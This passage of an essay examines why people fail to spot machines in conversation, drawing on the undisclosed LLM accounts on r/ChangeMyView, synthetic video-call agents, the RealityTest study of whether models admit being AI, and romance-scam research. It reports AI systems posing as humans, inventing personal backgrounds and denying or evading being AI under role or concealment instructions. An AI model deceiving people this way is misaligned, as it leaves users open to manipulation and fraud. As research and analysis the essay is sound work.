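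These figures treat every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. If the tenant mistakes Sophie for a person, she still gets to see the flat. Someone who is about to send his savings to a new friend has much more to lose. Acting on suspicion is better than never suspecting anyone if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > (false alarm rate ÷ hit rate) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

If one partner in five is a machine, suspicion is worthwhile only when a miss does at least about twice as much harm as a false alarm, and if one in fifty is, the harm must be about 24 times as great. Suppose the man would lose £10,000 to a machine, and that the time and embarrassment of the phone call he would insist on whenever he felt suspicious are as bad for him as losing £20. A miss is then 500 times as harmful as a false alarm, so his suspicion is worthwhile even if only one partner in a thousand is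 a machine. This assumes that the phone call would prevent the loss and that a false alarm leads to nothing worse than an awkward conversation, which would not be true if he broke off a real friendship.

Levine reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He writes that suspicion helps where deception is "pervasive or pernicious", but he also reports that it makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and that the gains and losses average out. In signal detection terms, a general warning mostly changes the criterion and leaves sensitivity unchanged. Such a warning is still useful when misses do much more harm than false alarms.

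People can follow this advice only if they know the stakes, and an encounter that ends in a serious loss can begin like a harmless one. A wrong-number text or a compliment on a photograph puts nothing at risk, so it is reasonable to answer without wondering who sent it. By the time money comes up, people may feel they have already settled whether the sender is a person, although they never considered it.

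The hit rate of 0.60 would probably also fall if machines were rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. For example, a baggage screener who has checked hundreds of harmless suitcases is more likely to overlook a knife. Something similar probably happens to a forum moderator who checks hundreds of accounts for the occasional bot.

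The comparison works less well for the tenant. A screener knows that she is searching and what a knife looks like, and her employer can test her with planted images. The tenant isn't searching for anything, and if she misses Sophie, nobody tells her, so she will go on thinking that machines are rarer than they are. But a conversation can last for weeks, which gives her many more chances to notice something than a screener gets from one look at a suitcase. Wolfe's finding is a reason to expect more misses when machines are rare, but we can't use it to estimate how many more.

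### Skimming, routine and distraction

People may also miss signs that they are dealing with a machine because they aren't paying enough attention. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Constantin (2019) describes reading samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The samples looked like ordinary press releases, news stories and fantasy novels when she skimmed them, but she found that they made little sense when she concentrated. A news story about unicorns named the animals after their "distinctive horn" and then gave them four horns. In a battle scene, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk.

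Whether Constantin noticed absurdities in text written by OpenAI's model depended partly on her interest in the subject. She read a sample about Spanish history closely and found it absurd, but a sample about video games, which bore her, seemed fine. A few of her acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when they tried to. She concluded that the model could already pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot".

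Her essay relies on introspection and on samples that OpenAI picked for their quality, but it identifies a habit that helps machine-written text go unnoticed. When a paragraph makes no sense to her, she tends to assume that she has missed something and to trust the author. She recommends treating such a paragraph as if she had never read it. Weizenbaum had seen the same habit in users of ELIZA, who invented clever reasons for its odd replies.

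Many conversations give people little reason to concentrate. Constantin quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that most polite talk, such as remarks about the weather or a mother's illness, needs only a sense of which words usually go together. The same is true of many practical exchanges. Someone who asks about viewing a flat expects a time, an address and a friendly closing line. If the reply contains these, she doesn't need to check whether the sender understands what it means.

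Constantin hoped that readers might learn to notice when they were not really focusing. Concentration was a good defence against GPT-2, which contradicted itself within a few lines. It is a weaker defence against recent models, because even a careful reader may find no contradictions in a routine message. The judges in the last section were concentrating, and many still failed. Inattention now probably matters most when a machine makes a mistake or says something that a person could easily check.

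People can also pay close attention to a conversation and still not ask who is on the other end. Humphrys's abusive program, MGonz, reacted only to the latest message and picked many of its replies by matching single words. When the stranger from Iowa asked "are there two people on your username?", MGonz asked when he had last had sex, because "there" was on a list of words about sex. It later told him that "paris is a beautiful city" because he had typed "new", which was on a list of holiday words.

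The stranger had good reason to be suspicious from the start. In Humphrys's log, the stranger opens with a computer command and then types "well hello". MGonz replies that it is not talking to him any more, then carries on talking, all within a minute. He noticed the repetition, but spent most of his effort defending his sex life. Humphrys thinks the program succeeded partly by provoking "emotions that blind the user to reason". Luck also helped, because the program had several lines complaining about being a computer and none of them came up.

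The lack of warning was not enough on its own to keep people talking. Several other people came across MGonz without warning in March and April 1989 and left almost at once. Because the man from Iowa was the one who stayed, his case is weak evidence of how often people fall for such a program.

Later visitors to a web version of MGonz knew it was a program, and some used that knowledge in their replies. One typed "you are simply responding to stimuli" three times in a row. Others still took offence. A newspaper columnist looking for material answered several of its questions and then called it "a rude robot".

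Humphrys also once fooled a friend in the opposite direction. The program ran only while he was logged out, but he could secretly send his own messages through it. The friend saw from his status that he was disconnected and asked "is this a ghost i'm talking to". He grew suspicious, even though a human was typing, because the messages contradicted something he knew, which is one of Levine's triggers. The man in Iowa, who argued with the program itself, had no such fact to go on.

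### Undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView

The most prominent recent case took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers ran LLM accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling the forum's users. The accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions. The paper's introduction mentions 34 accounts, but the released data contain 33.

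For each discussion, the system generated 16 possible replies. An LLM then compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies used no information about the user. For others, a second model read the user's posting history and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. A third group came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that earned deltas. The researchers also instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

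In many of the comments, the accounts claimed to be people with particular backgrounds, such as professionals, trauma survivors, or members of a racial, religious or political group. One claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. Readers' willingness to believe this may depend on whether they think a person wrote it, which they have no way to check.

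The public learned about the experiment from the people who ran it. The Zurich team contacted the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the posting had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. Jaidka and Ahmed report no case in which a user exposed an account before then. They studied only the accounts' comments, not the replies, so some users may well have had doubts or even voiced them. Publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account show that at least some users took the comments seriously enough to say they had changed their minds.

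The setting made suspicion unlikely. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed automation, so users had some reason to assume that machines were rare. Few would have guessed that anyone had a motive to automate arguments about school detention or Costco's roast chicken. The random delay removed reply speed as a clue. Together, the accounts posted about one comment per discussion, so most readers saw a single polished argument (median length 226 words) and no follow-up. A reader could have opened an account's profile and compared the personal claims in its other comments (accounts averaged about 46 comments), but people who are not suspicious seldom do that.

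After the disclosure, users and moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the accounts had impersonated people with painful histories, and that the researchers had profiled users. Some users asked how the researchers knew that the accounts arguing with their machines belonged to humans. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the team withdrew its draft paper, and the study's leader received a formal warning. Jaidka and Ahmed call the experiment "discontinued", although by their own chronology the posting had ended before anyone objected. They attribute the paper's withdrawal to the ethical backlash and do not mention errors in the data.

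After Reddit let the moderators release the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed analysed them. An LLM labelled each comment for claims about identity and authority.

| Feature of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Refers to or adopts any identity | 67.2% |
| Refers to an identity such as age, religion or nationality | 46.1% |
| Adopts an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Appeals to an outside source, such as research or a law | 74.8% |
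| Appeals to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Appeals to formal credentials | 3.9% |

The first two figures overstate how often the accounts addressed users personally. The second category was meant to capture references to the other person's identity, but the published examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or Americans and Europeans. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels themselves and found no systematic errors, so they may have used a broad definition. First-person claims matter more here, because an LLM has no profession, nationality or childhood. More than two in five comments made such a claim.

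The AI accounts also appealed to some authority in nearly every comment. In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. Nobody has yet compared AI and human comments from the same discussions, so part of the gap may come from differences in topic. The pattern appears only when someone counts across hundreds of comments, so a reader who sees one well-sourced reply has little reason to find it odd.

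### Video calls with an AI

People say they noticed the machine much faster when it had a face. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) describes 200 recorded video calls between paid volunteers and AI agents. Each agent combined an LLM with a synthetic voice and a moving, synthetic face. The volunteers had agreed to a study of "structured video calls" and expected to meet a "study representative". Nobody told them the representative was an AI, and the agents were instructed to present themselves as human and never mention AI. The pairs chatted, held a mock job interview, planned a party or made up a story.

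After the call, the researchers revealed that the partner had been an AI and asked how long it had taken to realise this.

| Time to realise, as reported afterwards | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 2.0% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| More than 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Never | 1.0% |

Only two of the 200 participants said they had never realised they were talking to a machine. Participants mentioned unnatural movement most often (18.0% of responses), followed by the tone and pattern of the voice (16.1%), facial expressions (11.3%) and a look that was too perfect (11.1%). Others noticed lips that did not match the words, or a head that kept bobbing. These signs were all in the picture or the sound. When participants rated realism, the agents' words received the largest share of "very realistic" ratings, and the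 visuals received the most "unrealistic" ones.

The reported times are probably too short. The question was how long it took "to realize that you were talking to an AI agent", and participants answered it right after learning that they had been. Someone who had only found the call a bit strange could easily remember this as recognition, and few people like admitting that a machine fooled them. One participant who chose "over 5 minutes" wrote that the mouth and face had revealed the agent "from the very beginning". Participants' behaviour doesn't show when they recognized the agent either, because they had to stay on the call for at least ten minutes to get paid.

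Even so, most of these people probably noticed something, since they described specific faults and the agents had many. The agents took an average of 3.8 seconds to start replying, compared with about a quarter of a second for people speaking English face to face. Yet delays made up only 6.6% of the cues participants mentioned, perhaps because people are used to bad connections on video calls. One of the two people who never realised said that glitches early in the call had distracted them from the possibility that they were talking to an AI.

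A moving face therefore seems to supply triggers for suspicion, such as lips out of sync with speech, that the text-only r/ChangeMyView accounts could not. This advantage of video may not last, since Barrington and colleagues expect agents to become more realistic quickly and describe their recordings as a benchmark for one moment in time. By contrast, the best software detector they tested on the same calls used only the transcript. For agents from one of the two companies, it could be set to miss 8% of the machines while wrongly flagging 8% of the humans. Detectors that analysed the voices and faces did much worse.

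## What happens when people ask

The woman who had doubts about her friend from the gardening forum could have asked whether she was talking to an AI. Most LLMs readily say they are AI unless they have been told to play a part, so a direct question can quickly clear up the confusion. But many people with doubts never ask directly, and a model told to play a human often answers that it is human.

### Where people have doubts

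In *RealityTest* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied both how people ask and how models answer. They began by asking a representative sample of 503 UK adults whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a human or an AI. About three in five had. (The paper gives their number as 301, but its figure of 62.6% fits the 315 reports that it goes on to classify.)

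Of those 315 reports, 284 concerned customer service, most often in retail or banking. Only 13 concerned social media and three concerned dating, and the researchers classified none as a financial scam. They think this reflects how rare such cases are. That may be right, but the survey could only record cases in which people had doubts. The tenant who texted with "Sophie" would have said she was never unsure, and so would the victim of a scam that worked perfectly. Customer service is also where people most expect to meet a chatbot, so they may wonder more often there whether they are talking to one.

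To find riskier cases, the researchers also read 50 Reddit threads with 1,957 comments. Some people had become suspicious because of em dashes or a dating match's odd punctuation. Others had been mistaken for machines themselves, such as call-centre workers tired of the accusation, or a user of the dating app Bumble whose match decided they were a bot and stopped replying.

The survey included questions about what had made people suspicious, whether they had looked into it and whether they ever found out. The paper doesn't report the answers, so we can't learn from it how often people in real life find out whether they were talking to a machine.

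### How people try to find out

The paper does show what people think they would say. The researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries four imaginary conversations each, in one of five languages. In one, "Charlie" from a children's charity thanks the reader for past support, asks for a monthly donation and instantly answers every hesitation with reassurance. Participants imagined starting to wonder about Charlie, then typed or recorded what they would say next to find out whether Charlie was a human or an AI.

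| What the participant did | Share of 3,152 replies |
|---|---|
| Asked directly whether the other party was a human or an AI | 30.9% |
| Asked about the other party's life, feelings or background | 18.0% |
| Requested an action, such as a video call or a photo | 10.7% |
| Tried a trick meant to expose an AI | 3.2% |
| Did not probe the other party's identity | 37.3% |

The last group is surprisingly large, given that everyone was told to find out. Some misunderstood the task, and others carried on with the conversation or ended it. But some, faced with a caller from "the bank", said they would hang up and ring the number on their card, which is arguably a better check. It wouldn't tell them whether the caller was a machine, but it would also protect them from human fraudsters, who can truthfully say that they are human.

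A few participants disguised their tests as small talk. One told a caller who posed as an old friend that they had forgotten the friend's birthday, which was a pretence, and asked for the date. Another recited the first seven letters of the alphabet when an energy company asked for a postcode.

People's choice of approach depended more on the situation than on their language, their age or whether they were typing or speaking, although the situation predicted it only modestly. They were least likely to ask directly in dating, social media and scam scenarios. In dating scenarios, they more often requested something like a video call, and AISI's summary of *RealityTest* suggests that this is because a direct question could offend a real match. People therefore avoid the question in some of the situations where a mistake would harm them most. They probably avoid it even more often in real life,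 where nobody tells them to investigate and they could offend a real person.

In an earlier study, *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argued that models should always say what they are when asked, but conceded that this cannot help people who never think to ask. Their example is the kidnapping scam in which criminals clone a relative's voice to demand a ransom. A father who hears what sounds like his daughter crying on the phone is unlikely to ask whether he is talking to an AI.

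### What the machines answer

The second half of *RealityTest* put the participants' direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or a match on a dating app, and no instructions about whether to reveal that it was an AI. Only a clear admission counted as disclosure, so an evasive answer was a failure. The table gives the paper's estimates for 12 of the text models, all available in spring 2026.

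| Model | Developer | Disclosed when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 52% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 31% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 23% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 13% |
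| Mistral Large | Mistral | 8% |

The speech models ranged from 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 57% for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. Knowing a model's developer doesn't help much in predicting disclosure, as the two OpenAI text models show. More capable models don't necessarily disclose more either, since Anthropic's large model, Opus, did not disclose more than its small one, Haiku.

The wording of the question mattered even more than the choice of model, accounting for 26% of the variation in the text models' answers compared with 18%. Even Haiku admitted to being an AI only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. Someone on a dating site asks in whatever words come to mind, without knowing whether they work well. Repeating the question may not help either. When the researchers asked a text model the same question in five separate runs, 86% to 97% of its answers, depending on the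 model, matched its usual one.

The models also disclosed least in the roles where people are least inclined to ask. Text models disclosed that they were an AI in 72% of answers when collecting information, 40% when doing customer service, 23% when playing a scammer and 17% when playing a date. Their instructions did not tell them to hide it. A plausible reason is that a date is a human character, so a model playing one answers the question in character.

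Asking about someone's background, the second most common approach, seems to work badly against a model in a professional role. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) covers 16 models that anyone can download. When asked about their knowledge and expertise, the models mentioned being an AI in over 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36% when they had a professional role. When the role was neurosurgeon, they did so in fewer than 4% of answers to the first question.

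An operator who wants to hide that a chatbot is a machine can tell it to lie. *RealityTest* tested this with the three text models and three speech models that had most often disclosed that they were AI.

| Instructions to the model | Disclosed when asked directly |
|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| A role | 52–78% |
| A role, plus one sentence telling it to hide that it is an AI | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no instructions to below 5% with the extra sentence. Anthropic sets a much stricter standard in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It tells Claude to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", a line quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Some of the model's failures may have been evasions rather than denials, but a person who asked would still not have learned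 that they were talking to an AI.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test of three commercial models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The researchers gave each model a detailed human persona and told it to keep up the pretence. They then asked it five questions of the kind an ordinary user might ask, 20 times each. None of the models disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 trials.

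The tests differ too much to treat the rise from 0% to between 3% and 27% as progress. Gressel and colleagues' persona came with a whole life story, and Gausen and colleagues found in their earlier study that more detailed roles can lower disclosure. *RealityTest* also tried the extra sentence only on the models that had done best without it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appear in both tests, each disclosed 13% of the time in *RealityTest* when given a role and no instruction to hide anything, so the role alone had already stopped most disclosure.

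Gausen and colleagues argue that training models to disclose that they are AI would still help against fraud, because criminals would have to work to suppress the disclosure. At present, they can do so by typing a sentence.

*RealityTest* found no general tendency for models to become more likely to admit they were machines as a conversation went on, at least up to 20 turns. Depending on the topic, the same model could become more likely to admit it, less likely, or show no change.

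### When the suspect is human

In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake, taking a human for a machine. They analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations from a crisis helpline in India, where trained human counsellors wrote to people in distress and were not allowed to use AI. Using an LLM to search the conversations, they found 1,157 in which the client voiced a suspicion that the counsellor was an AI. The share of such conversations rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. More clients may have had doubts that they didn't voice, and the search was designed to skip vague questions such as "Are you real?"

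Nearly all of these suspicions were wrong. The only exceptions would be cases where a counsellor secretly used AI or a client was asking about the automated messages that opened many of the chats. The counsellors were human throughout, so the most likely reason for the rise is that clients had become more used to chatbots. One client, who had spent a year talking to AI apps, asked a counsellor to drop the formal tone.

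The LLM also labelled what the counsellor might have done to arouse suspicion.

| Possible trigger | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| None that was clear | 46.6% |
| Did not answer the client's questions | 17.9% |
| Repetitive replies | 14.6% |
| Impersonal replies | 12.5% |
| Slow replies | 8.5% |

These figures are rough, because human raters who labelled the same conversations often disagreed about the triggers. But most of the behaviour in the table is what one would expect from an overworked person. Shah and colleagues point out that counsellors handled several chats at once and used standard safety scripts. Slow replies are a particularly odd reason to suspect an LLM, which can answer in seconds; the gardener became suspicious because her friend replied too fast.

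In 84.3% of the conversations where the client was suspicious, the counsellor offered reassurance. Of the clients who were reassured, 54.8% became less suspicious, 27.6% moved on without comment and 13.2% kept pressing. In the rest of the conversations, the counsellor steered the client back to their problem. About half of these clients moved on, but 31% ended the conversation.

Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance works much better than avoidance. They are probably right, but the counsellors chose how to respond, and those who avoided the question may already have been in conversations that were going badly. In 133 of the 182 cases of avoidance, the suspected trigger was that the counsellor had not answered the client's questions. That label may also be circular, since avoiding a question about AI is itself a failure to answer.

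The reassurance in these chats was true, but clients had little way of knowing that. One counsellor suggested looking up the staff on the organisation's website. Another wrote "I assure you; this is not ai!", but a machine could have written the same message.

### What a denial is worth

An answer is evidence only if machines and humans give it at different rates. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. For the answer "I'm human", it is

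likelihood ratio = share of machines that claim to be human ÷ share of humans that claim to be human

When someone denies being a machine, the new odds that they are one equal the old odds multiplied by a ratio, the rate at which machines make this denial divided by the rate at which humans do. If the ratio is well below 1, the denial is reassuring. If machines deny it as often as humans do, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

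Judging by the helpline, humans who are asked claim to be human about 84% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because some counsellors reassured the client without plainly denying that they were a machine, and people on a dating site may answer differently. For machines, the rate depends on the model and its instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI 92% of the time in its *RealityTest* roles, so it claimed to be human at most 8% of the time. Across all the graded answers in *RealityTest*, the models claimed to be human 35% of the time. The models that Gressel and colleagues tested kept up their human persona every time.

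The table shows the probability that a partner who claims to be human is a machine, for someone whose estimate before the claim was 5%, 20% or 50%.

| How often the machine claims to be human | Likelihood ratio | Chance was 5% | Chance was 20% | Chance was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 35% | 0.4 | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 100% | 1.2 | 6% | 23% | 54% |

If a machine always denies being one, a denial slightly raises the chance that the speaker is a machine, because humans sometimes brush the question off. Evasion isn't much of a clue either, since the models evaded in 20% of their answers and the counsellors in 16% of theirs, a ratio of about 1.3.

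A "yes" to the question "Are you an AI?" is almost conclusive, because people hardly ever claim to be one except as a joke. Asking is therefore worthwhile, even though a "no" may be very weak evidence that the speaker is human.

The person asking doesn't know which row of the table applies. A bank that uses a chatbot to save money may have no reason to make it lie, and a denial in the bank's chat window is then fairly good evidence. A fraudster will choose the bottom row, so a denial is least reliable when the person most needs to rely on it. This problem could get worse as more ordinary chatbots admit to being machines, because believing a denial becomes more reasonable and a fraudster gains more from a machine that always denies being one.

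Asking for an action can work better than asking a question, if a human can perform the action and the machine can't. At present a live video call is a fairly good test, because most people in the DeepSpeak experiment said they had recognised the synthetic face within seconds. But the gardener learns much only if the call takes place. Suppose every text-only machine would refuse a call, and so would 60% of real online friends, because they were shy or busy. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which would raise a 50% chance that the friend is a machine to only about 63%.

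### Why people believe the answer

People seldom consider how reliable the answer is, and they usually don't need to. If someone asks a shop assistant whether she works there, or a caller whether he is from the gas company, the answer is nearly always true. In these cases people rely on what Levine calls the truth default, the presumption that others are honest. When someone suspects they are talking to a machine, a denial can restore that presumption because it sounds like the evidence they were looking for.

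Experience with chatbots may also mislead people. Anyone who has asked an ordinary AI assistant what it is has probably had an honest reply. Gausen and colleagues found that most of the text models they tested almost always disclosed that they were AI when their only role was that of a helpful assistant. Someone who has learned to expect this will take a denial as good evidence that they are talking to a person, without realising that the same model behaves quite differently in another role. Among the *RealityTest* participants, those who used AI more were somewhat more likely to ask directly, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

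Politeness also discourages people from asking twice. Asking whether someone is a machine is already slightly rude, and several participants apologised for it or explained that they were only curious. Asking again after a clear "no" amounts to calling the other person a liar. If the gardener's friend from the forum is human, a second question could damage the friendship. A second "no" would also be no better evidence than the first. It is therefore both polite and sensible for her to drop the subject, even though she has learned almost nothing.

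Even an answer that doesn't deny using AI can reassure people. In a week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, one participant didn't know that a new friend was an LLM, but found its replies so kind that they seemed like an AI's, and asked whether the friend was using AI to write them. The LLM replied that it was typing in between work projects. That didn't answer the question, but the participant believed it, and came to picture the friend as a programmer who worked from home and missed his parents.

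## How fraud carries people past their doubts

The participant who asked a new friend about using AI accepted a reply about work projects as an answer. Fraud victims accept equally weak explanations, sometimes for years, and researchers were studying why long before LLMs existed. Although those victims doubted a story rather than whether a human was telling it, the ways fraudsters settle doubts also seem to work on people who suspect they are talking to a machine.

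### The course of a romance scam

For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people who had fallen for a false relationship online. Sixteen had lost money, between £300 and £240,000. The relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years.

The scammer sets up a dating profile with stolen photographs, declares love very early and suggests moving the conversation away from the dating site. The scammer then grooms the victim for a period without mentioning money. Next comes a request for money, and if the victim pays, the scammer asks for more, sometimes for very large sums. The scam ends only when the victim accepts that it is a fraud and stops paying.

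Some of the women Whitty describes believed they were writing to an American soldier in Iraq who was about to retire to Britain and marry them. He asked them to look after some bags during the move. Once a woman had agreed, a "diplomat" telephoned. He told her that the flight was late, the diplomatic seals on the bags were about to expire, and she had to pay to keep the bags moving. She paid, then heard that her payment had come too late and that customs had found cash and gold in the bags, which led to more fees. Some women flew to Ghana to sign for the cash. Men with guns held them in a room for a couple of days, showed them some of the cash and let them go. They went home still believing the story and kept paying until the police told them the truth.

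Romance-baiting scams, which build trust or affection over weeks of messages before steering the victim into a fake investment, follow a similar course. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analyses 26 manuals for running these scams. While building trust, the scammer claims that he or a relative has a background in finance and tries to find out whether the victim is interested in investing. Before introducing the fake investment, he often asks for something small, such as a gift, to see whether the victim will comply. The first investment is small too, and the victim can withdraw the "profits". The sums then grow until the victim can no longer get anything back.

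### What the parts do

Fraudsters start with small requests because people who have granted one are more likely to grant the next. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique and explain it by people's wish to stay consistent. Lea, Fischer and Evans (2009), whose work on errors of judgement in fraud victims Whitty summarises, found it in several kinds of scam. Agreeing to a small request also makes a later one harder to question. A woman who has agreed to store the soldier's bags has already accepted that the soldier, the bags and the move are real, so if she questions the fee, she has to question all of them.

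The early withdrawal works differently because it looks like evidence. A cautious investor might well test a platform by withdrawing some money before putting more in. An honest platform would allow this, but a fraudulent one would too if its operators were willing to give up a little money, so she learns almost nothing from the test. Similarly, a chatbot's claim to be human is poor evidence when machines make that claim as often as people do.

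*Understanding scam victims* (2009) describes other techniques. It was written by Stajano, a computer security researcher, and Wilson, a presenter of the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*. Wilson and his colleagues had recreated several hundred scams on unsuspecting people, filming them with hidden cameras and later returning their money. Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles from these scams.

| Principle | What the fraudster relies on |
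|---|---|
| Distraction | People overlook whatever lies outside their immediate interest |
| Social compliance | People have learned not to question authority |
| Herd | People relax when others seem to be taking the same risk |
| Dishonesty | People who have done something illegal hesitate to seek help |
| Deception | People take things and strangers for what they appear to be |
| Need and greed | People are easier to steer once someone knows what they want |
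| Time | People in a hurry reason less |

Authority is the most obvious of these. Wilson, posing as a policeman, ordered a man to stay in his chair or face arrest, then drove off with the man's money. The man sat there for more than 20 minutes. In Whitty's interviews, every woman's suitor held a position such as general or successful businessman, and diplomats, lawyers and doctors later appeared to support the story.

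Stajano and Wilson observe that people recognise those they know very well but are poor at checking whether a stranger is who he claims to be, such as a police officer or a bank clerk. People now also need to check whether a stranger is human, and they have had little practice at it.

Time pressure works even in slow frauds. The preparation may take weeks, but the victim then has to decide about the money at once, as the woman with the expiring seals did. Stajano and Wilson cite research showing that people in a hurry switch from weighing reasons to following their feelings.

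Isolation keeps victims from hearing other people's doubts. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed people from inside scam operations, report that scammers move victims to encrypted apps, where a dating site's safeguards don't apply. One former worker described persuading victims to prove the relationship was serious by deleting their dating apps. Lea, Fischer and Evans found that victims also tended to isolate themselves by not telling family and friends, perhaps because they suspected what they would be told. Levine lists a warning from a third party as one trigger for suspicion, and a victim who tells nobody is unlikely to get such a warning.

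When doubts come up anyway, a skilled fraudster agrees with them. A driver in Las Vegas refused to let Wilson park his car because a fake valet had robbed him before. Wilson praised the car and suggested the driver park it himself, right in front, where Wilson could keep an eye on it. Then he asked for the keys, and the driver handed them over. A victim whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed had told her online partner that his investments looked risky. He said her caution was good and apologised for making her uncomfortable. Later he asked her to help manage his account and let her decide how much to invest. Both victims took a precaution that felt sufficient but did not protect them.

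This research shows how fraud deceives its victims, but not how often these techniques succeed. Whitty interviewed only people who had been taken in, and *The Real Hustle* was made for entertainment. One woman refused to give her details to the programme's fake recruitment agency because she worked with the police to help fraud victims, and the producer cut her from the episode.

### Five hours on the phone

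A fraud can succeed even when its reassurances fail. In *Betting on Scams*, Levy (2025) retells the case of Charlotte Cowles, a journalist who had written a weekly business column for the *New York Times*. She put $50,000 in cash in a shoebox and gave it to a stranger.

The fraud began with a caller who claimed to be from Amazon. Callers told Cowles that someone had stolen her identity and opened bank accounts in her name, and that the accounts were involved in money laundering and drug trafficking. The story was alarming but plausible, because the callers knew her home address and social security number. They presented themselves as officials who could help, and demanded the cash only after establishing this story. They kept her on the phone for nearly five hours and warned her to tell no one, because her phone might be monitored.

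At one point she told the man on the line, "I don't even believe that you're a CIA agent". He failed to reassure her, but she went along with him anyway. By then she was frightened, exhausted and cut off from anyone who might have told her to hang up. Levy thinks her impaired state explains much of what she did, though he suspects she was also betting that the callers were who they claimed to be.

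Cowles gave her account after losing $50,000, and she may remember more doubt than she felt at the time. But if her account is roughly right, more suspicion would not have saved her, while ending the call might have. Hanging up and ringing the number on the bank card, as some *RealityTest* participants said they would, works even for someone too tired or confused to judge who is calling.

Exhaustion explains much less about romance scams. Levy points out that their victims sleep, go to work and have weeks to reconsider. People texting with an LLM have the same breaks. A voice agent could in principle apply the pressure that Cowles faced, and unlike a human caller it would not get tired.

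### Are victims gullible?

Given Cowles's profession, it is hard to blame her loss on ignorance about money. A victim's knowledge can even help the fraudster. Pam, one of Whitty's interviewees, found her supposed suitor's story "all very feasible" because she recognised the air base he named. Lea, Fischer and Evans list overconfidence based on background knowledge as one of victims' typical errors.

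Victims do not seem to be careless readers either. The blog post *Grifters* summarises a 2009 report from the UK's Office of Fair Trading, which found that victims tended to put more effort into analysing scams than other people did. This counts against the idea that victims pay because they never stop to think, but it doesn't show that careful thought makes people easier to defraud. Someone who is tempted by a message has more to think about than someone who deletes it at once.

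Some people are clearly more at risk from these scams than others, so Asyalı and colleagues go a little too far when they regard vulnerability as a universal human tendency and not a personal failing. Whitty cites earlier research in which victims of romance scams scored higher on romantic beliefs, especially the tendency to idealise. One of the men she interviewed had fallen for the same scam more than 40 times, and criminals sell each other lists of past victims. Circumstances matter too. Levy describes "recovery scammers", who look for people who have just lost money to a fraud and offer to get it back for a fee.

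Most people could probably fall for some story at some point, but very few fall for any particular one. According to UK National Fraud Authority figures quoted by Whitty, about 37 million British adults received unsolicited communications in 2011. About a million sent money in reply, and just under half of those people were defrauded, which is roughly one in 75 of all recipients. A fraudster has to find the few who will fall for his story.

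### Why an implausible story can pay

Emails that promise a share of an African fortune strike most readers as absurd. On one website that collects such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country, although many people now associate Nigeria with this fraud. Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that the absurdity helps the fraudster.

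Sending a million emails costs almost nothing. The expense begins when people reply, because someone has to write back to each of them, often many times. A person who corresponds for two weeks and then sees through the story costs money and brings in none. In a slightly simplified form, Herley's formula is

profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

where N is the number of people who get the email and d is the share of them who would eventually pay. The fraudster ends up corresponding with a share t of these payers and a share f of everyone else. G is the net gain from a payer, and C is the cost of a wasted conversation.

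To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a fraudster writes to a million people, of whom 100 would pay, and gains $2,000 from each of them who replies. If he sends a plausible message, 90 of the payers reply, but so do 20,000 people who will never pay. If he sends an absurd one, only 40 payers and 500 others reply.

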